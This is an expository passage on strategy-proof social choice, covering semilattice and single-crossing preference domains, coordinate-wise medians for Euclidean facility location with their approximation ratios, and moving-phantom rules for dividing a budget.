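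The result fails if the assumption is weakened so that the lower parts of the two rankings can differ, as they can in the earlier theorem on linked domains. Chatterji and colleagues give a domain of eight rankings of four outcomes that meets this weaker condition and has a well-behaved rule for two voters, but is not semi-single-peaked.

The weaker condition is enough if the rule must always choose some voter's peak. Chatterji and colleagues show that if an anonymous strategy-proof rule of this kind exists for an even number of voters, the outcomes must form a line with the threshold at one end. Preferences then only have to decline in one direction from the peak, the same direction for all voters. For example, choosing the highest peak is strategy-proof if every voter likes outcomes less the further they are above that voter's own peak, however the voter ranks those below it.

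### Semilattice single-peakedness

Chatterji and Massó (2018), in *On Strategy-proofness and the Salience of Single-peakedness*, extended this approach to grids, sets of projects and infinite sets of outcomes. They derived an order from the rule itself, using a method due to Anna Bogomolnaia. In this order, x is at or above y if the rule chooses x when half the voters have peak x and the other half have peak y. In the example with the bridge and road, 11 is at the top, 00 is at the bottom, and 10 and 01 are in between, unranked relative to each other.

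The richness assumption depends on this order. Suppose y is above x, and z is not between them in the order. The domain must then contain a preference with peak x that ranks y above z, and another with peak y that ranks x above z. If a well-behaved rule exists for an even number of voters and the domain is rich in this sense, Chatterji and Massó prove that

- the order is a semilattice, so any two outcomes have a join, the lowest outcome at or above both;
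- when half the voters have peak x and half have peak y, the rule chooses their join, x ∨ y;
- every preference in the domain is semilattice single-peaked.

A preference with peak x is semilattice single-peaked if, for all outcomes y and z, the voter likes x ∨ y at least as much as z ∨ y. Equivalently, outcomes never get better as we move up the order from x, and any outcome w that is not above x is no better than x ∨ w.

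For the bridge and road, the join of two sets of projects is their union. For a voter with peak x = 10, setting both y and z to 01 gives x ∨ y = 11 and z ∨ y = 01, so the voter must like 11 at least as much as 01. No other choice of y and z adds a restriction. Among strict rankings, this allows the three in the table with peak 10, and the same calculation for the other peaks gives the remaining 11. These 14 rankings cannot all be single-peaked on the same line, because a line with four outcomes has only eight single-peaked rankings.

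To see why the rule must choose the join, suppose two voters with peaks x and y get z. Then z is at or above both x and y. A voter with peak z who faces a voter with peak y can get z by reporting x, so strategy-proofness requires an honest report to give z too. This puts z at or above y, and the same argument works for x. Now suppose w is also above x and y but not above z. Then z is not between x and w, so by richness some preference with peak x ranks w above z. A voter with this preference could get w instead of z by reporting w, because the rule chooses w when the peaks are w and y. This would violate strategy-proofness, so every outcome above both x and y must be at or above z, which makes z their join.

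By definition, semilattice single-peakedness means that nobody can gain by lying when the rule chooses the join. The theorem's more surprising part is that the order must be a semilattice and the rule must choose joins. Together these results lend some support to Gul's conjecture that every strategy-proof rule is a generalized median voter scheme on some grid. With finitely many outcomes, we can label each outcome by the set of outcomes it is not at or below. The label of a join is then the union of the two labels, so the two-bloc rule takes the median of the two blocs' votes and a phantom vote on each coordinate of a cube. But preferences only need to be single-peaked in the direction of the phantom.

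Conversely, if preferences are semilattice single-peaked, the rule that chooses the join of all the peaks is well-behaved for any number of voters, even if the domain is not rich.

### The remaining assumptions

Chatterji and Massó define richness in terms of a rule, so we can't check it from the list of preferences alone. Richness holds for the usual well-behaved rules when voters may have any single-peaked preference on a line, any multidimensional single-peaked preference on a grid, or any separable preference over sets of projects. Neither richness nor strong path-connectedness implies the other.

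It also differs from Nehring and Puppe's conditions R1 and R2, which assume a property space. Unrestricted preferences are generalized single-peaked for a suitable list of properties, but they are not semilattice single-peaked when there are at least three outcomes.

The theorem also needs the peaks-only assumption. Chatterji and Massó give five rankings of four outcomes with no recognizable single-peaked structure. For two voters with these rankings, there is still an anonymous strategy-proof rule that chooses any outcome both rank first, but it depends on more than their peaks.

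With an odd number of voters, the two blocs cannot be the same size. Chatterji and Massó reach the same conclusion by adding an invariance condition. When all peaks are at x or y and one bloc has one more voter than the other, moving a voter from the larger bloc to the smaller must not change the outcome. This condition excludes the plain median of three, which requires full single-peakedness. Without invariance, they derive a more complicated condition for three voters but could not determine whether it is enough for a well-behaved rule to exist.

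### Why full single-peakedness still matters

A larger domain of preferences usually allows fewer strategy-proof rules. With a status quo of 4, a member with peak 2 may prefer a budget of 0 to one of 1. If the committee used the plain median instead and the other two peaks were 0 and 1, this member would get 1 by reporting honestly and 0 by reporting 0. The median is therefore manipulable when the domain includes the extra preferences allowed under the status quo rule.

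In *On Strategy-Proofness and Semilattice Single-Peakedness*, Bonifacio and Massó characterized all well-behaved rules on the domain of semilattice single-peaked preferences and found that they are closely related to the join. Huaxia Zeng later pointed out that the paper's Theorem 1 was false, and Bonifacio and Massó (2021) gave a counterexample and proved a corrected version in *Corrigendum to "On strategy-proofness and semilattice single-peakedness"*. Chatterji and Zeng interpret the characterization as showing that, on most semi-single-peaked domains, the only one of Moulin's phantom rules to survive is the one with every phantom at the threshold.

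A designer who has already chosen one of these rules needs only a one-sided condition on preferences, but keeping all of the rules available requires single-peakedness. This is because a preference is single-peaked on a tree exactly when it is semi-single-peaked for every possible threshold. Similarly, a preference over sets of projects is separable exactly when it meets the semilattice condition for every combination of quotas in two-voter voting by committees.

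A minimally rich domain is single-peaked on a tree exactly when all the tree's extreme rules are strategy-proof, so we don't need to test every threshold. An extreme rule starts from one of the tree's leaves (an outcome with only one neighbour) and chooses the outcome nearest that leaf among the peaks and the outcomes between them. On a line, the two extreme rules choose the lowest and the highest peak.

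The main step of the proof in *A simple characterization of single-peaked domains* shows that if the extreme rules are strategy-proof, no voter with peak t can prefer a to b when b lies between t and a. Suppose a voter does. Choose a leaf beyond a, or a itself if it is a leaf, and let all the other voters have peak b. If the voter reports t honestly, the outcome is b, because everything between b and t is further from the leaf than b. If the voter reports a, the outcome is a, so the voter gains by misreporting.

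### What lotteries and other rules add

When a rule may use chance, strategy-proofness means that no lie can raise a voter's chance of getting one of their k best outcomes, for any k. The rule that picks a voter at random and chooses that voter's peak satisfies this on every domain. It is also anonymous, peaks-only and unanimous, so we can't infer anything about preferences from the existence of a random rule with these properties.

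Chatterji, Sen and Zeng (2016) excluded this lottery by requiring a compromise property. Roughly, when two halves of the electorate have different peaks but the same second choice, that second choice must have some chance of winning. They also assumed strong path-connectedness, as Chatterji and Massó note. Under these assumptions, a strategy-proof, peaks-only random rule that respects unanimity exists if and only if the domain is single-peaked on a tree.

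The compromise property explains why the conclusion is stronger than for deterministic rules. Suppose half the voters have peak 7, the other half have peak 9, and everyone's second choice is 8. A rule with its threshold fixed at 4 chooses 7, so 8 has zero probability. Drawing the threshold at random from all the outcomes gives 8 a positive probability, and the resulting rule is strategy-proof when preferences are single-peaked. Chatterji and Zeng (2019) extended the analysis to decisions with several components, where the corresponding condition is multidimensional single-peakedness.

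In their later taxonomy, Chatterji and Zeng return to rules without chance and classify the domains that allow rules other than dictatorship. Under the richness conditions described earlier, which require the domain to contain two exactly opposite preferences, every such domain is either semi-single-peaked or "semi-hybrid". On a semi-hybrid domain, voters can rank the outcomes in a middle zone so freely that every two-voter, peaks-only, strategy-proof rule has a dictator there, although the other voter may have influence elsewhere.

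They tell the two kinds of domain apart by giving two voters the two opposite preferences and then swapping them. A strategy-proof, peaks-only rule can choose the same outcome in both cases only on semi-single-peaked domains. Requiring the same outcome in these two cases is much weaker than requiring full anonymity, which applies to all profiles.

These larger domains can also have strategy-proof rules that depend on more than peaks. For example, if the threshold is 4, everyone with peak 0 ranks 1 second. The earlier rule for a committee where every member with peak 5 ranked 4 second therefore also works here, with 0 replacing 5 and 1 replacing 4. Two members with peak 2 may rank 0 and 1 differently, so their peaks do not determine the outcome. Chatterji and Zeng show that if every strategy-proof rule that respects unanimity depends only on peaks, and at least one of these rules is anonymous,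 the domain must be single-peaked.

### Single-crossing preferences

Suppose a town can choose low, medium or high spending on schools, and its voters have three possible rankings:

- low, medium, high;
- low, high, medium;
- high, medium, low.

A voter with the second ranking might pay for a private school unless the public schools were very good. Each spending level comes last in one ranking, but if the levels are ordered along a line, only the two at the ends can come last in a single-peaked ranking. These preferences are therefore not single-peaked in any order. They are single-crossing, because as we go down the list, the preference between any two spending levels switches at most once, and always towards the higher one.

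Saporiti and Tohmé, in *Single-Crossing, Strategic Voting and the Median Choice Rule*, prove that choosing the median peak among an odd number of voters is strategy-proof and group strategy-proof for single-crossing preferences. This remains true if some options are removed first. They mention income taxes as an application, where voters with different productivity may have preferences over tax rates that are single-crossing but not single-peaked.

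These domains do not satisfy the assumption that every outcome is somebody's peak. In the example, medium spending is nobody's favourite. If every outcome were a peak, single-crossing would imply single-peakedness. Let y lie between x and z, and arrange the voters so that those with peak x come first, then those with peak y, then those with peak z. Voters with peak y prefer y to z, and voters with peak z prefer z to y. Single-crossing allows the preference between y and z to switch only once along this order, so voters with peak x must also prefer y to z.

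By the same argument, voters' preferences are always single-peaked over the outcomes that are peaks. The median peak is one of these outcomes, so single-peakedness holds wherever the rule relies on it.

Saporiti and Tohmé also depart from the usual framework by considering all single-crossing profiles together. The preferences one voter may report then depend on the others' preferences, whereas the theorems above give each voter a fixed domain. Saporiti and Tohmé show that voters can still reach the median outcome if they elect one of themselves to choose the policy instead of voting on it directly.

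### Single-dipped preferences

In the earlier example of siting a waste plant along a road, residents have single-dipped preferences, which means each has a worst site and likes sites more the farther they are from it in either direction. Each resident's peak is therefore at one end of the road. With an odd number of residents, majority voting between the two ends is strategy-proof, anonymous and peaks-only, and it chooses any site that everyone ranks first.

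The assumption that every outcome is a peak again fails for this rule, because only two outcomes can be peaks. Any preference between two outcomes is trivially single-peaked. The rule is also not onto, because it never chooses a site between the ends. Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Khare (2026), in *Strategy-Proof Set-Valued Choice on Single-Dipped Domains*, review earlier work showing that if residents may have any single-dipped preference, a strategy-proof rule that respects unanimity can choose only the two ends. On smaller single-dipped domains, a strategy-proof rule for n voters can have up to 2ⁿ possible outcomes.

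Basu Mallik and colleagues then allow the outcome to be a set of sites, such as a shortlist, but require each chosen site to be some resident's favourite. Strategy-proofness now leads to voting by committees, in which residents vote separately on each end. For example, nine residents could shortlist one end alone if at least six of them prefer it, and otherwise shortlist both.

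## What happens when preferences are fixed by distance?

Suppose a town is choosing a site for a library on open ground, and each resident wants it as near to home as possible in a straight line. Economists call such preferences Euclidean. They are multidimensional single-peaked, so every generalized median voter scheme is strategy-proof for them. But the earlier theorems that exclude all other onto rules do not apply, because two residents with the same peak always rank all sites the same way.

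Those theorems rely on voters who share a peak but rank the other alternatives differently. Nehring and Puppe's condition R2 requires this directly. The proofs by Border and Jordan and by Le Breton and Sen use voters with the same peak who give the coordinates different weights. Jia (2026) explains in *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* that this variety lets a proof treat the coordinates one at a time. Straight-line distance is the same whichever way the axes point, so if a strategy-proof rule for Euclidean preferences decides each coordinate separately, the rule itself must determine the axes.

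### Two medians of the same three peaks

Suppose three residents have peaks at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the axes run east and north, the median on each axis is 0, so the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0).

The axes can also be turned by 45 degrees, so that they run north-east and north-west. On the north-east axis, the peaks are then at 0, 0.71 and 0.71, so the median is 0.71. On the north-west axis they are at 0, −0.71 and 0.71, so the median is 0. These medians give the point (1/2, 1/2) on the original axes.

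Both rules are strategy-proof, by the earlier argument about boxes. Each resident's option set is a rectangle with sides parallel to the axes in use (or a segment or a point), and an honest report selects the point in that set nearest to the resident's peak.

The turned rule would not be strategy-proof on Border and Jordan's domain. Under that rule, the option set of the resident at (0, 0) is the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and an honest report gives the midpoint. If this resident minded distance to the east more than distance to the north, with a loss of 4x² + y², their favourite point on the segment would be (0.2, 0.8). They could get that point by reporting it as their peak.

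Some strategy-proof rules do not split along any axes. For example, the town could always choose the point in a round park nearest to resident 1's home. Resident 1 is a dictator under this rule, and the options form a disc, which has no axes.

### Which rules are strategy-proof in the plane?

Kim and Roush proved in *Nonmanipulability in two dimensions* (1984) that every continuous, anonymous and strategy-proof rule for Euclidean preferences in the plane takes a median with phantoms on each of two perpendicular axes. A rule is continuous if small changes in the reports cause only small changes in the outcome. The axes can point in any direction, but they must be the same at every profile.

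Peters, van der Stel and Storcken added two related results in 1992 and 1993. *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location* (Goel and Hann-Caruthers, 2020) collects all three results for an odd number of voters, n. In each row below, the anonymous strategy-proof rules that meet the extra requirement are exactly the coordinate-wise medians with the stated number of phantoms.

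| Extra requirement | Phantoms on each axis |
|---|---|
| Continuous | n + 1 |
| Chooses any outcome that is everyone's peak | n − 1 |
| Efficient | None |

The first two rows match Moulin's results on a line, but the last row does not, since on a line a designer can use n − 1 phantoms without losing efficiency. The last row agrees with Nehring and Puppe's efficiency theorem for two dimensions, except that the designer can now choose the direction of the axes.

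Kim and Roush found that these rules cannot be efficient in three or more dimensions. If three voters have peaks (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), taking the median on each of the usual axes gives (0, 0, 0), which is at distance 1 from every peak. The point (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) is about 0.82 from each peak, so all three voters prefer it.

The rule is efficient in the plane, but a group of voters can still manipulate it. In the library example, the residents at (1, 0) and (0, 1) both prefer (1/2, 1/2) to (0, 0), and they can get (1/2, 1/2) if both report it as their peak.

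The second row of the table does not list continuity because the other requirements imply it. Peters, van der Stel and Storcken showed in 1993 that a strategy-proof rule in the plane is continuous if and only if its range is convex, meaning that the rule can produce every point on the segment between any two of its outcomes. An onto rule can produce every point in the plane, so its range is convex and the rule is continuous. Continuity can fail in a majority vote between two sites. Each resident votes for the nearer site, so someone who lives almost halfway between them can switch the outcome by changing their report very slightly.

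### More than two dimensions

Jia proved that continuity and a convex range are equivalent in every finite dimension, and then described the anonymous strategy-proof rules that satisfy three further conditions:

- **Unanimity.** If all voters report the same point, the rule chooses it.
- **Translation equivariance.** If all the reports move by the same distance in the same direction, so does the outcome.
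- **Bounded individual influence.** When the other reports stay fixed, one voter cannot move the outcome arbitrarily far.

These rules are exactly the ones that use a single set of perpendicular axes with the same unit of length (an orthonormal frame) and choose the peak with a fixed rank (an order statistic) on each axis. With seven voters, a rule could choose the third-lowest peak on one axis and the median on another. It could not choose the lowest or highest peak on any axis, because one voter could then move the outcome as far as they liked by reporting an extreme peak. With three voters, a rule must therefore choose the median on every axis.

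Translation equivariance makes sense when no location is special in advance, but it excludes phantoms at fixed places. Jia's example is the median of five peaks and two phantoms at 0 on a line. If the peaks are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the outcome is 2. If every peak falls by 3, the outcome falls to 0, whereas translation equivariance requires −1. Jia's theorem is therefore narrower than the planar results, which cover phantoms anywhere. The general description in three or more dimensions, without assuming translation equivariance or bounded influence, is still open.

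### How the proof finds the axes

Jia's proof starts from option sets, which Bordes, Laffond and Le Breton had also used to study manipulation by groups in *Euclidean Preferences, Option Sets and Strategy Proofness* (2012). An honest voter gets one of the points in their option set nearest to their peak. If the rule is continuous, this nearest point is unique. Suppose two points in the option set, c and c′, were equally near to a voter's peak and no other point in the set was nearer. If the peak moved slightly towards c, the voter would have to get c. By continuity, the voter would then get c at the original peak too. By the same argument, the voter would also get c′ at the original peak, which is a contradiction. A closed set that has a unique nearest point to every point in space must be convex, so every option set is convex.

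The next step fixes the reports of all but two of the n voters and defines b to be at or above a if the rule chooses b when the remaining two report a and b. This order is like the one Chatterji and Massó derived from a well-behaved rule. It has a highest point because option sets are bounded, and the rule chooses that point whenever either of the two voters reports it.

The highest point depends on the n − 2 fixed reports, and Jia shows that it defines a smaller strategy-proof rule for n − 2 voters. For example, if the original rule on a line chooses the fourth-lowest of seven peaks, the smaller rule chooses the third-lowest of five.

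The axes come from the smaller rule. On each of its option sets, the original rule combines three voters' reports like a median, which is compatible with straight-line distance only if the median is taken along perpendicular axes. Considering reports from outside the set then shows that its sides must be parallel to those axes, so the set is a box.

Jia then shows by induction that all the boxes have the same axes. If all the boxes are bounded, removing two more voters gives a smaller rule. If any box is unbounded, all of them are unbounded in the same directions. One of these directions is an axis of every box, and the rule splits into a rule on that axis and a rule in one fewer dimension. Once the smaller rule is shown to choose fixed ranks on common axes, the original rule must use the same axes and add one to each rank.

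### What the median costs in total distance

Distance can also measure how good a site is. A rule's approximation ratio is the largest possible ratio between the residents' total distance to the chosen site and the smallest total distance possible for any site. On a line, the median has a ratio of 1 because it always minimizes total distance.

In the plane, its ratio is at most √2, or about 1.41. The coordinate-wise median minimizes the total of all the horizontal and vertical distances. For any one resident, the horizontal and vertical distances to a site add up to at least the straight-line distance and at most √2 times that distance. Therefore

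total distance to the median
≤ total horizontal and vertical distance to the median
≤ total horizontal and vertical distance to the best site
≤ √2 × total distance to the best site.

Goel and Hann-Caruthers found the exact ratio for an odd number of voters,

√2 × √(n² + 1) / (n + 1).

With three voters, the total distance to the coordinate-wise median can be up to about 1.12 times the minimum. This happens, for example, when the peaks are (−2, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 1). The median is (0, 0), with a total distance of 5, but the best site is (0, 1), with a total of 4.47. As the number of voters grows, the worst-case ratio approaches √2. An even number of voters can reach √2 exactly. If half the voters have their peak at (1, 0), half have it at (0, 1), and the rule breaks ties towards the lower value, the median is (0, 0) and each voter is 1 away. From any point on the segment between the two peaks,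 the average distance is about 0.71.

The same argument in d dimensions gives a bound of √d, which grows with the number of parts in a decision. Gravin and Jia (2025), in *Approximation guarantees of Median Mechanism in ℝᵈ*, proved that the ratio never exceeds √(6√3 − 8), or about 1.55, in any dimension. They placed the median at the origin and the best site at distance 1, then looked for the peaks that maximize the ratio. The only constraint is that, on each axis, half the peaks lie on each side of the origin. Their examples approach the bound as the number of dimensions grows, so no smaller constant works in every dimension.

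### Can another strategy-proof rule do better?

Goel and Hann-Caruthers proved that, for an odd number of voters in the plane, no anonymous strategy-proof rule without lotteries has a lower ratio than the median. Jia extended this result to every finite dimension and any group of three or more voters.

To see why, suppose some anonymous rule had a lower ratio. When all the peaks coincide, it must choose that point, because the lowest possible total distance is zero. Jia moves all the reports far in a suitable direction, applies the rule, and moves the outcome back. In the limit, this gives a translation-equivariant rule whose ratio is no higher. For example, with two phantoms at 0 and five peaks on a line, moving the peaks far to the right leaves both phantoms below them, so the limiting rule chooses the second-lowest peak. A low ratio also bounds each voter's influence, so the limiting rule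 must choose fixed ranks on perpendicular axes.

Such a rule cannot have a lower ratio than the median. Reversing the direction of an axis changes the rule, for example by turning the second-lowest rank into the second-highest, but doesn't affect the ratio. The outcomes of all the reversed rules form the corners of a box that contains the median. Total distance is a convex function of the site, so it is no greater at the median than at the worst corner.

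A rule that treats voters unequally can do better than the median when there are few voters. Suppose four voters have peaks (1, 1, 1), (2, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 2). On each axis, the values are 0, 0, 1 and 2, so the median is (0, 0, 0) if ties go to the lower value. Its total distance from the peaks is 7.73, compared with 5.20 for (1, 1, 1). The median's ratio for four voters in three or more dimensions is therefore at least (1 + 2√3)/3, or about 1.49. Other ways of breaking ties have the same problem.

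Jia's alternative counts one voter's report twice and takes the median of the resulting five reports. If this voter's peak is (1, 1, 1), the outcome is (1, 1, 1). If the peak is (2, 0, 0), the outcome is (1, 0, 0), with a total distance of 6.89. Jia proves that the rule's ratio is exactly √2 in two or more dimensions.

This advantage disappears as the electorate grows. In any fixed dimension, the best ratio achievable by a strategy-proof rule, anonymous or not, approaches the median's highest ratio across all electorate sizes. Jia's proof turns a good rule for a very large electorate into an anonymous rule for a small one. It holds the most influential places in the large electorate fixed and assigns each of the others at random to one of the few real voters. The outcome then hardly depends on the assignment, so averaging it over assignments gives an anonymous rule that is nearly strategy-proof,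 and exactly strategy-proof in the limit. For fixed numbers of voters, the best ratio without anonymity is still unknown in three or more dimensions.

### Choosing the axes at random

Since every choice of axes is strategy-proof, a town could also draw them at random before the vote. Barak (2026), in *Facility Location Mechanism Design*, proved that this lowers the ratio for expected total distance in the plane to 4/π, or about 1.27. The proof of the upper bound resembles the one for √2. The parts of a segment of length 1 along the two axes add up to √2 for the worst axes, but to 4/π on average. Barak also showed that no lottery over the voters' own peaks has a lower ratio than 4/π.

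Total distance may not be the right objective if the town cares most about residents who live far from the library. In *Strategyproof Mechanisms for Euclidean Facility Location Problems under Lp-norm Social Cost*, Chan, Lin and Wang (2026) replace it with the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the distances, which gives long distances more weight as p rises. They confirm Goel and Hann-Caruthers's conjecture that the median's ratio in the plane is 2^(1 − 1/p) when p is at least 2. This ratio rises towards 2, which is the ratio when only the longest distance counts. Randomly rotating the axes helps only when p is below 2. In *The Exact Approximation Ratio of Uniformly Rotated Coordinate-wise Median*, Song (2026) found the exact ratio with random rotation for p between 1 and 2.

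For larger p, Chan and colleagues recommend a different lottery, which chooses the mean of the peaks with probability one half and a random voter's peak otherwise. For p = 2, its ratio is at most 1.21, compared with 1.41 for the median. Voters could gain by exaggerating if the lottery always chose the mean, but the random choice removes this incentive. If one of n voters misreports their peak by a distance δ, the mean moves at most δ/n closer to their true peak, which reduces their expected distance from the outcome by at most δ/(2n). However, if the lottery picks this voter's report, the outcome is δ away from their peak instead of exactly on it. This adds δ/(2n) to the expected distance, so the voter cannot gain.

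### The geometric median

The geometric median is the point that minimizes total distance. It is anonymous and efficient, but it isn't a coordinate-wise median, so the planar theorem implies that voters can manipulate it.

For the peaks (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), the geometric median is about (0.21, 0.21). If the resident at (1, 0) reports (1, 0.15) instead, the median moves to about (0.25, 0.29), and its distance from this resident's home falls from 0.816 to 0.805. It is as if each report pulls the outcome towards itself with the same force, so reporting a peak further away in the same direction changes nothing, but a voter can gain by changing the direction of the pull.

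The gain in this example is small. In *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023) give another three-voter example, where a lie reduces the distance between the outcome and the voter's ideal point by a factor of almost 1.15, and they prove that this factor can be arbitrarily large in other cases. In their worst cases, the other voters' reports fall almost along a line, and the manipulator gains by reporting a point closer to that line. They warn that if everyone does this, the vote may ignore every dimension except the most polarized one.

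Such large gains require very particular peaks. El-Mhamdi and colleagues show that if many voters' reports are drawn independently from a sufficiently smooth distribution, the possible gain is very likely to stay below a bound that depends on the distribution. The geometric median may therefore be acceptable for a large electorate.

### Dividing a budget

Preferences based on distance also help when a council divides a fixed budget among three or more items, where the only strategy-proof rules were dictatorships under additive preferences with diminishing returns. Suppose each voter has an ideal division and ranks the others by their L1 distance from it, which is the sum of the absolute differences on all the items. The voter then values each unit of money equally until an item reaches its ideal amount, and not at all after that. Apart from ties, these preferences are additive with diminishing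 returns, but the ideal division again determines the whole ranking, so the impossibility result no longer applies.

Taking the median for each item does not work, because the medians may not add up to the budget. If three voters each want to spend 100% on a different item, every median is 0%. If their ideals are (50, 50, 0), (50, 0, 50) and (0, 50, 50), every median is 50%, for a total of 150%.

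Rupert Freeman, David Pennock, Dominik Peters and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan solved this problem with "moving phantoms" in *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals*. Their rules use n + 1 phantoms that move continuously from 0 to 100%, each at its own pace and never backwards. At every moment, each item has a median, taken over the voters' amounts for that item and the phantoms. These medians are all 0 at the start and all 100% at the end, so at some moment they add up to 100%. The rule stops the phantoms there and uses those medians as the budget.

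No voter can gain by lying. Suppose a voter with ideal p gets the division x by being honest. If the voter lies while the phantoms stay still, the medians become y. As on a line, any median that changes moves further from the voter's ideal amount, so the distance from p grows by the full distance between x and y. The phantoms must then move until the medians add up to 100% again. They move all the medians in the same direction, so the total movement equals the difference between 100% and the sum of y, which is at most the distance between x and y. The second step can therefore at most undo the harm from the first.

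The movement of the phantoms determines how the rule shares the budget. In the "independent markets" rule, they stay evenly spaced, at 0, t, 2t and so on, until they reach 100%. When three voters each want to fund a different item, the medians are all t, so the phantoms stop at t = 1/3 and each item gets a third. If three of five voters want to spend everything on books and the other two want to spend it all on evening opening, the split is 60% to 40%. Another rule in the family, which minimizes the total L1 distance, would give books the whole budget. Freeman and colleagues showed that it is the only moving-phantom rule that is efficient for every number of items, so a council that wants proportional shares may have to accept some inefficiency.

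With two items, the possible divisions form a line, and the independent markets rule becomes the median with evenly spaced phantoms. Jennings and colleagues showed that this is the only proportional strategy-proof rule. Freeman and colleagues had already proved this for rules that are also anonymous and continuous.

Proportionality in this sense only concerns voters who want to fund a single item. In 2022, Ioannis Caragiannis, George Christodoulou and Nicos Protopapas extended the idea to all profiles by measuring how far a rule's outcome can be from the mean of the voters' ideals. They found that evenly spaced phantoms are the best strategy-proof choice for two items and designed the best moving-phantom rule for three.

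With two items, the moving-phantom rules are the only strategy-proof rules that are anonymous and continuous and treat the items alike. In 2024, Mark de Berg, Rupert Freeman, Ulrike Schmidt-Kraepelin and Markus Utke constructed a rule outside this family that meets the same conditions with more than two items.
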